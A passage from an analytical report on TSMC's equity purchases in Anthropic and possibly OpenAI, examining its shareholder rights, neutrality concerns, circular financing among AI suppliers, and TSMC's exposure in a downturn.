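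The purchases do little to spread TSMC's risk. 林承志 (2026), in *台灣AI供應鏈雙重依賴*, pointed out that manufacturing contracts depend on demand for chips, while the stakes tie TSMC to the value of the developers' shares. These risks are different, but if customers lost interest in AI, TSMC's orders and the value of its Anthropic shares would probably fall at about the same time.

A quick sale in 2027 would suggest, but not prove, that TSMC mainly wanted the return. TSMC said it had bought Arm shares to strengthen ties with customers, and it started selling them after five months.

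Zhang's explanation and the hope of a profit seem the most likely reasons for the Anthropic purchase, because neither depends on $500 million changing how Anthropic behaves. The funding explanation is more plausible for OpenAI. TSMC may also have joined partly because so many other companies in the supply chain did, and being the only large one to stay out could have looked like a lack of confidence. No one at TSMC has said this, but the cost of joining was low.

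### Votes, board seats and supply promises

TSMC has limited formal rights at Anthropic. It bought Class N stock, whose holders are mainly "strategic business partners" and which has no vote except where the law requires one, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Delaware law generally lets a class of shareholders vote on charter changes that would harm that class in particular. TSMC would have little say even then, because it bought only about 1.9% of the Class N stock sold in the private placement, and Amazon and Google already held other Class N shares. It also cannot convert its shares into voting stock and keep them.

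Class A stock would have given TSMC little influence. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the company's directors. The co-founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the remaining directors, so all the Class A holders together could not elect a director against the founders' wishes.

The table shows what TSMC and the developers have made public about each kind of right.

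| | Anthropic | OpenAI, if TSMC buys |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | None on ordinary matters | Not disclosed; preferred stock in private companies usually has a vote |
| Board seat | None disclosed | None disclosed |
| Information | Public reports; no special right disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Promise to buy from TSMC or to supply chips | None disclosed | None disclosed |

The analysts cited by 三立新聞網 did not think TSMC was seeking a board seat. They compared the purchases with TSMC's investment in Arm, another small stake that gave it no control.

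Anthropic's agreements with other investors link money and chips more closely. According to Rijo's review of the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed with its S-1 on 26 October, Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, a form of debt, instead of cash rent for chips. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, and some of Amazon's money depends on how much computing capacity it delivers.

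Rijo listed no contract with TSMC among those exhibits. That is only partial evidence, because Anthropic filed them two weeks before it named TSMC as a buyer. Companies also have to file only their most important contracts, and Anthropic blacked out many commercial details in those it filed. EconoTimes's report on the later filing of 10 November gave the price, the lack of a vote and the separate commitments, but no supply terms.

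A promise to supply Anthropic would also be difficult to put in a contract, because TSMC would have to reserve capacity for Broadcom, Nvidia or Amazon and rely on them to pass the chips on. OpenAI could make such an agreement more easily for Jalapeño.

TSMC gets some rights just by being a shareholder. In Delaware, a shareholder with a proper purpose can inspect certain company records, such as board meeting minutes. These records would rarely include the detailed chip forecasts that TSMC wants.

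Shareholders can also sue a public benefit corporation if they think its directors have failed to balance profit against its public purpose. To sue a listed company, they need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. TSMC's Anthropic stake is far above $2 million. OpenAI is private, so the minimum is 2%, about fifty times what TSMC would own.

### Whether the stakes threaten TSMC's neutrality

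Now that TSMC owns part of Anthropic and may buy part of OpenAI, other AI developers could worry that it will favour those two companies when it allocates its scarce capacity. 三立新聞網 reported the day after the board vote that TSMC's neutrality was something to watch.

The worry is clearest for custom chips. If TSMC gave more 3-nanometre wafers to OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, OpenAI would benefit directly, and TSMC would have fewer wafers for Google's TPUs or AMD's processors. A delay of a few months could seriously hurt a competitor, which might never find out why its chips were late.

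TSMC would find it much harder to favour Anthropic. Anthropic and many of its competitors use chips from several designers. If TSMC made more Nvidia GPUs, Nvidia and the cloud companies would decide who got them, and some would probably go to OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

TSMC also has very little to gain from favouritism. If favouring Anthropic raised its value by 1%, TSMC's original $500 million stake would gain $5 million. A customer that brings in just 1% of TSMC's expected 2026 revenue pays it about $1.76 billion a year, so TSMC would be foolish to risk losing one for that gain. If TSMC bought an equal amount of OpenAI stock, it would also have little reason to favour either company over the other.

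TSMC already has closer ties to some customers than to others. 林承志 described how TSMC uses Nvidia's software and AI models in its factories to simulate manufacturing processes and find defects. Nvidia is therefore a supplier to TSMC as well as its biggest customer. That could worry AMD more than TSMC's tiny stake in Anthropic does.

Confidential information may be a more practical problem than favouritism. TSMC often learns about changes in chip orders before the public does. If it learned that a cloud company was cutting orders for chips meant for Anthropic, and then sold its Anthropic shares, it could be accused of insider trading. The cloud company might also become more careful about what it told TSMC. TSMC could reduce this risk by keeping customer information from the staff who manage its investments.

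The concern would grow if TSMC bought much larger stakes, received a board seat, or agreed to reserve capacity for a developer it partly owned. Customers may also care about appearances, since they cannot see how TSMC divides its wafers.

TSMC has made no known public statement on how the stakes will affect its neutrality. The accounts by Newtalk新聞, EconoTimes and RYT9 quote no rival foundry, competing developer or competition authority on the subject. Regulators may not have had to review the Anthropic purchase. US law requires buyers to notify the competition authorities before many large purchases of voting shares, but the rule generally does not cover non-voting stock such as Class N. It could cover OpenAI's preferred stock if the shares carry votes, although small, passive investments are often exempt.

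## Whether the money goes in a circle

TSMC's investment in Anthropic looks like circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer whose spending returns to the supplier, directly or through other companies. Anthropic spends heavily on computing, and some of that spending reaches TSMC.

Debate over circular deals grew quickly in autumn 2025, after Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI and OpenAI agreed to fill data centres with Nvidia chips. Smith (2025) wrote in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* that within a month almost every article about a possible AI bust mentioned such deals. The full headline of a French technology site's article, *Le géant taïwanais des semiconducteurs TSMC annonce un investissement de 1 milliard*, describes TSMC as joining the circular financing of an AI bubble.

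### Following $1 billion around the circle

Suppose a chip designer buys $1 billion of new shares in an AI developer, and the developer spends all of it on rented computing. Suppose also that half of that spending pays for equipment and that 70% of the equipment money goes to the chip designer.

1. The designer pays $1 billion and receives shares.
2. The developer pays the $1 billion to cloud companies.
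3. The cloud companies spend $350 million of it on the designer's chips. The rest covers other equipment, buildings, electricity, staff and profit.
4. The designer reports $350 million of revenue. If the chips cost it $100 million to make, its gross profit is $250 million.

The designer still has $750 million less cash than it started with, but it now owns shares that cost $1 billion. It has made $250 million if the shares hold their value and lost $750 million if they become worthless.

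Someone reading the designer's accounts sees $350 million of chip sales and cannot tell that the designer's own money paid for them. If the stock market values the designer at ten times its revenue, those sales could add $3.5 billion to its market value. Cloud companies may also take the developer's spending as a sign of demand and order more chips.

Suppliers in many industries fund their customers without misleading anyone. Carmakers, for example, lend to their buyers, who repay the loans from their wages. TradeIdea's *The AI Boom Is Financing Its Own Demand* (2026) proposes a similar test for AI, which is whether the AI company can eventually pay its supplier with money from independent customers.

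If the developer in the example uses its $1 billion of computing to sell $1.5 billion of services, it can pay for the next year's computing itself, and the designer has made an ordinary investment in a growing customer. If the developer sells only $300 million of services, it needs $700 million from someone else to buy the same amount of computing again, and the designer's sales last only as long as investors keep covering the shortfall.

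If other investors would have bought the developer's shares at the same price, the designer's investment created no extra chip sales.

### The contracts behind Anthropic's other supplier-investors

Four of the companies that bought Anthropic stock alongside TSMC also have large contracts to supply Anthropic. The table compares what each has invested or offered to invest with what Anthropic has agreed to pay it. It leaves out investments made before 2026.

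| Supplier | Money invested or offered | Anthropic's contracted payments | Supplier's money as a part of the payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $1 billion of stock, up to $42 billion of notes | About $125.2 billion over five years | Up to 34% |
| Google | $10 billion of stock, up to $10 billion more | At least about $121.3 billion | 8% to 16% |
| Microsoft | $1 billion of stock | At least $47.2 billion through June 2033 | 2% |
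| AMD | $2.5 billion of stock, up to $2.5 billion more | Not published | Not known |
| TSMC | $500 million of stock | None disclosed | None |

Broadcom's arrangement with Anthropic is the closest to a full circle. Anthropic leases from Broadcom equipment built around Google's TPU chips, for an average of about $25 billion a year. Rijo reported that Anthropic can cover up to $42 billion of the rent with notes but cannot draw any of it in cash.

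The notes normally carry 9% interest a year. Anthropic does not pay the interest in cash either. Each quarter the interest is added to the debt and starts to earn interest itself. After five years, $1 billion of notes would grow to:

$1 billion × (1 + 0.09 ÷ 4)²⁰ ≈ $1.56 billion

The rate rises to 13% for notes issued during what the agreement calls a breach period. At that rate, $1 billion would become about $1.9 billion.

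The $42 billion is a limit, and Anthropic did not expect to issue any of the notes before its IPO, according to *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. The notes can convert into Anthropic shares. If Anthropic defaults on certain payments, much of the remaining rent could fall due at once, and its ability to pay that rent with notes would be limited. The support could therefore shrink when Anthropic needed it most.

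Under its July agreement, AMD buys up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock in stages, as Anthropic receives AMD's chips and puts them into use. AMD paid $2.5 billion early, which covers the first $2.5 billion of those purchases.

Anthropic plans to use up to two gigawatts of AMD's chips, starting in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists About $2.5 Billion AMD Stock Purchase* (2026). Gigawatts measure the electricity the equipment uses. AMD and Anthropic have not published a price. As a rough guide, *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return* (Chang, 2026) describes a $60 billion purchase of about 1.5 gigawatts of TPUs, or $40 billion per gigawatt. At that price, two gigawatts of AMD's chips would cost $80 billion, and AMD's full $5 billion would pay for about 6% of them.

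Google's purchase halved the financing that Anthropic could still request from it, from $20 billion to $10 billion, Zinner reported.

Microsoft's $1 billion is small compared with the $47.2 billion that Anthropic owes it, a figure Cape Fear Advisors took from the final prospectus. Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon.

Suppliers get more power from their contracts than from their shares, though Zinner cautioned that having contractual rights does not mean a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

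### What OpenAI's suppliers have put in

OpenAI's suppliers have provided even larger sums, though in several different forms.

| Supplier | What it provides | What OpenAI buys |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 billion of investment, announced in February 2026, and a $105 billion guarantee signed in August | Nvidia GPUs, mostly through cloud companies |
| Amazon | Up to $50 billion of investment, $35 billion of it conditional | An extra $100 billion of cloud computing over eight years |
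| Microsoft | A stake of about 27% as of October 2025 | An extra $250 billion of cloud computing |
| AMD | The right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each | Up to six gigawatts of AMD GPUs |
| TSMC | Up to $500 million of stock approved, no purchase reported | TSMC makes the first Jalapeño chip, developed with Broadcom |

The Amazon, Microsoft and AMD terms come from announcements those companies and OpenAI made between October 2025 and February 2026. Later funding rounds will have reduced Microsoft's percentage.

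Under its deal with OpenAI, AMD provides AMD shares rather than cash. OpenAI earns the shares in stages, as it buys chips and as AMD's share price reaches a series of targets, the last of which is $600. EconoTimes reported that AMD opened at $515.21 on 11 November. At that price, all 160 million shares would be worth about $82 billion, though OpenAI would not yet have earned all of them.

Nvidia's support has changed form several times. The $100 billion plan of September 2025 was only a letter of intent, and by February 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was calling it "never a commitment". In July came reports of a $250 billion guarantee to help OpenAI lease a data centre, according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026). The guarantee that Nvidia signed in August was for $105 billion, as recorded by Francis (2026), in *Is there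 an AI bubble?*

A guarantee is a promise to pay if someone else does not. It costs Nvidia nothing while OpenAI pays its bills, but Nvidia could owe billions if OpenAI stops. The guarantee also makes lenders and landlords more willing to deal with OpenAI, so Nvidia can support chip sales without spending cash upfront.

Nvidia has done this for other customers too. By its July quarter, it had disclosed up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments for new data centres, according to The Information (cited in Parekh's *AI: Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net*, 2026). Francis put the value of Nvidia's stakes in its customers at $99 billion in late July, up from about $7 billion a year earlier. Some of that increase probably came from rising valuations rather than new investment.

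### How far the label fits TSMC

By the middle estimate of TSMC's share of computing spending, about 4 cents of each dollar, its $500 million investment in Anthropic would bring back about $20 million of revenue:

$500 million × 3.9% ≈ $19.5 million

TSMC takes in about that much in an hour. Even the high estimate, 10.4%, gives $52 million. By comparison, the chip designer in the earlier example got back 35% of its investment as revenue.

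If OpenAI spent TSMC's money on Jalapeño chips, some of it would return to TSMC more directly. If TSMC received 20% of the price, $500 million of orders would bring it $100 million. That is still less than 0.1% of the revenue TSMC expects in 2026.

TSMC's money was only 1.9% of Anthropic's private placement, and neither company has disclosed any promise by Anthropic to buy chips in return. TSMC is paid mostly by chip designers, which owe it money for their orders whether or not Anthropic pays its bills. The investment is therefore circular only in a loose sense. TSMC has funded a customer's customer, but the amount is far too small to inflate its own sales much.

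Other companies' deals matter much more to TSMC's revenue. TSMC makes the TPUs that Broadcom supplies for Anthropic, as Tom's Hardware reported. If Anthropic pays $42 billion of rent with notes, Broadcom has to wait for its money but still has to pay TSMC in cash for the chips. If TSMC receives 8% to 20% of what Broadcom charges, roughly $3 billion to $8 billion of TSMC's revenue would come from chips Broadcom supplied on credit.

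If Anthropic failed to repay the notes, Broadcom would bear the loss and TSMC would keep the money it had already received. TSMC would lose sales later, when Broadcom ordered fewer chips.

Parekh compares Nvidia to a central bank for demand because it lends to, invests in and guarantees the companies that buy its chips. In the same comparison, TSMC is a central bank for supply because its factory spending determines how many advanced chips the industry can get. By buying stock in OpenAI and Anthropic, TSMC has begun to use a little of its money to support demand as well.

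The comparison shows how many companies depend on these two, but it makes them sound safer than they are. A central bank can create money in a crisis, whereas Nvidia and TSMC would have to use their own cash or borrow, probably just as their sales were falling.

### The critics' best case

Critics worry more about how much demand would remain without all these investments than about any single one. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing is "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

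The US Federal Reserve also raised concerns in its November report on financial stability, which 樊 (2026) summarises in *美联储重磅报告*. The report described how GPU makers help smaller companies borrow by guaranteeing what the chips will be worth later. The GPU makers often buy shares in the borrowers too. The Fed concluded that suppliers could lose far more in a downturn than their balance sheets show.

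For example, suppose Nvidia guarantees that a GPU will be worth at least $10,000 in three years. If the borrower defaults and the chip sells for $4,000, Nvidia owes the lender $6,000. Used GPUs would be cheapest when too many companies had bought them, which is also when Nvidia would sell the fewest new ones.

Something similar happened in the telecoms industry around 2000. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent money to new phone and internet companies, which used it to buy the lenders' equipment. Lucent had promised roughly $8 billion of this financing by 2000. It had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to one borrower, the wireless internet company Winstar.

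The equipment makers reported fast growth while the lending lasted. Then investors stopped funding the new companies, which had too few paying customers to survive. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, and many others failed at about the same time. Lucent lost the loans and the future orders, and its annual revenue fell by more than half between 2000 and 2002.

The Fed expects the pace of data-centre investment to pass that of the 1990s telecoms boom soon, 樊 reported. Borrowing for advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Some lenders are already nervous. In October, bonds issued by CoreWeave, a cloud company that relies heavily on Nvidia's chips, yielded more than 15%, according to Parekh.

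Outsiders also have trouble working out who is paying whom. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' own filings and counted 18 supply, investment and hosting relationships:

- Both sides named each other in four.
- Only Anthropic named the partner in eight.
- Only the partner named Anthropic in four.
- Neither side named the other in two.

Google's parent, Alphabet, referred to Anthropic as "a private company" in its filings. Akamai disclosed a contract worth about $11.6 billion, but Anthropic's prospectus did not name Akamai. Companies usually have to name a partner only when the relationship matters to their own finances, so a contract can be very large for Anthropic and still too small for Alphabet to have to explain.

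Anthropic's prospectus has sections on its main shareholders and related parties, but these cover holders of voting stock. Its supplier-investors hold non-voting Class N stock, so they do not appear there. Readers have to piece together these companies' roles from other parts of the document.

Anthropic told investors that Broadcom's roles as supplier and lender create "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect Anthropic's access to computing. Robert Leitao, a managing partner at Rothschild & Co, told Reuters that the financing was a concentrated bet that two companies would earn enough revenue to support it.

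Others worry about who will take the losses. Nigel Green, chief executive of the financial advisory firm deVere Group, warned before the IPO that Anthropic's listing would pass the loop on to ordinary investors, according to Gibson's *Anthropic's $2trn IPO puts AI's circular money machine on trial* (2026). In *This is the problem with the circular AI economy* (2026), Rana Foroohar of the Financial Times compared Nvidia's financing of its customers to a "Jenga tower".

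TSMC's $1 billion does little to change these risks. The critics' strongest point about TSMC is that it may be building factories for orders that its customers helped create through loans and guarantees.

### Revenue and cash needs

The developers have real customers, which is the best answer to the critics. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025. By April 2026 it had passed $30 billion, and more than 1,000 businesses were each spending over $1 million a year, according to Miami Herald's *Anthropic tops $30 billion run rate, seals deal with Broadcom*. Anthropic earned $17.0 billion in the third quarter.

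Anthropic said it expanded its agreement with Google and Broadcom because of this growth, and that it was "building the capacity necessary" to serve its customers. A company buying that much computing would naturally say this, but the revenue supports the explanation.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About $68 billion | About $50 billion |
| Growth from a year earlier | 1,127% | 77% |
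| Computing commitments | $895.4 billion | More than $665 billion, reportedly |
| Commitments divided by annualised revenue | About 13 | About 13 |
| Latest fundraising | About $117 billion kept from the IPO and placement | About $11 billion received of a planned $20 billion |

Anthropic's annualised figure is its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. The commitments cover many years, so neither developer has to pay 13 years' revenue at once. Francis estimated that about half of Anthropic's commitments are due before the end of 2030, which is roughly $105 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue would have to rise by more than half just to cover that, and it has other costs. At its recent growth rate, its revenue could reach that level within months, but if growth stopped now, Anthropic could not pay for what it has ordered.

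Anthropic's near-term commitments are much easier to cover. Zinner reported that about $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months from 30 September. The public offering alone raised about $91.6 billion, so Anthropic could pay these commitments in full without using its revenue or the supplier-investors' $26 billion.

Most of Anthropic's new money came from investors who sell it nothing, which weakens the claim that suppliers are paying for its orders. Green's warning still applies, though, because those investors would lose money if Anthropic could not earn enough to pay for its later commitments.

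Anthropic still needs to borrow. It offered the investment firm Blackstone a return of more than 10% to help finance the $60 billion TPU purchase, Chang reported. Investors who expect that much probably see a serious risk of losing money.

OpenAI is harder to defend than Anthropic on these figures. Its revenue is growing more slowly, and because it isn't publicly listed, it depends more on large private investors, several of which are also its suppliers. Supplier money therefore makes a bigger difference to OpenAI's spending than to Anthropic's.

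Some of the developers' revenue also comes from inside the industry. Microsoft, for example, sells computing to Anthropic and uses Claude in its Copilot products. Many AI start-ups pay for models with venture capital, and their spending would fall if that funding ran out. The published revenue figures do not separate these customers from hospitals, banks or individuals, who pay from income earned outside the industry.

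Another reply is that much of the suppliers' money buys shares. Lucent's customers had to repay their loans, and many went bankrupt when they could not. Anthropic never has to repay TSMC's $500 million, so TSMC's investment cannot push it into default. The same is true of the other stock purchases, but not of Broadcom's notes or the leases Nvidia has guaranteed.

Another difference is that telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than they needed, and most of it sat unused for years after the crash, whereas AI companies in 2026 are short of computing. Anthropic spent about $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, Rijo reported, and TSMC cannot make enough 3-nanometre chips. But shortages can lead customers to order more than they need, so this one does not show that demand will last until TSMC's new factories open.

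### What a downturn would cost TSMC

If both developers' shares became worthless, TSMC would take a one-time loss of the $500 million it paid for its Anthropic stock, plus up to $500 million more if it had bought OpenAI stock.

Unused factories could cost TSMC much more. The company plans to spend about $62 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, based on the midpoint of its range. The table shows the cost if customers never needed part of that new capacity, spread evenly over five years. The even spread is a simplification because buildings last longer than machines.

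| Part of 2026 spending that sits unused | Wasted investment | Cost per year for five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 25% | $15.5 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 50% | $31.0 billion | $6.2 billion |

If 1.6% of one year's spending went to waste, TSMC would lose as much as it would if both stakes became worthless. The table covers only one year's spending.

The missing orders would probably reduce TSMC's profit by a larger percentage than its revenue, because its factory costs would barely fall. In 2023, when phone and computer makers cut their orders, TSMC's revenue fell 4.5% in Taiwan dollars and its net profit fell more than 17%, though part of the drop in profit came from the cost of starting its 3-nanometre process. If the nearly $90 billion profit estimated for 2026 fell by the same percentage, TSMC would earn more than $15 billion less in a year.

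TSMC can limit the damage by delaying orders for machines, leaving factory buildings empty until it needs them, and converting equipment from one process to another. Phone and computer makers could also use some of the advanced capacity, though probably not all of it and perhaps only at lower prices.

TSMC's stakes and its factories would not always lose value together. If Anthropic lost customers to Google, its shares could fall while TSMC stayed just as busy making Google's chips. If Anthropic found a way to serve its customers with far fewer chips, its shares could rise while TSMC's orders fell, but the gain would offset only a small part of TSMC's losses. To make up for a $15 billion fall in profit, the Anthropic stock would have to gain about 30 times what TSMC paid for it.
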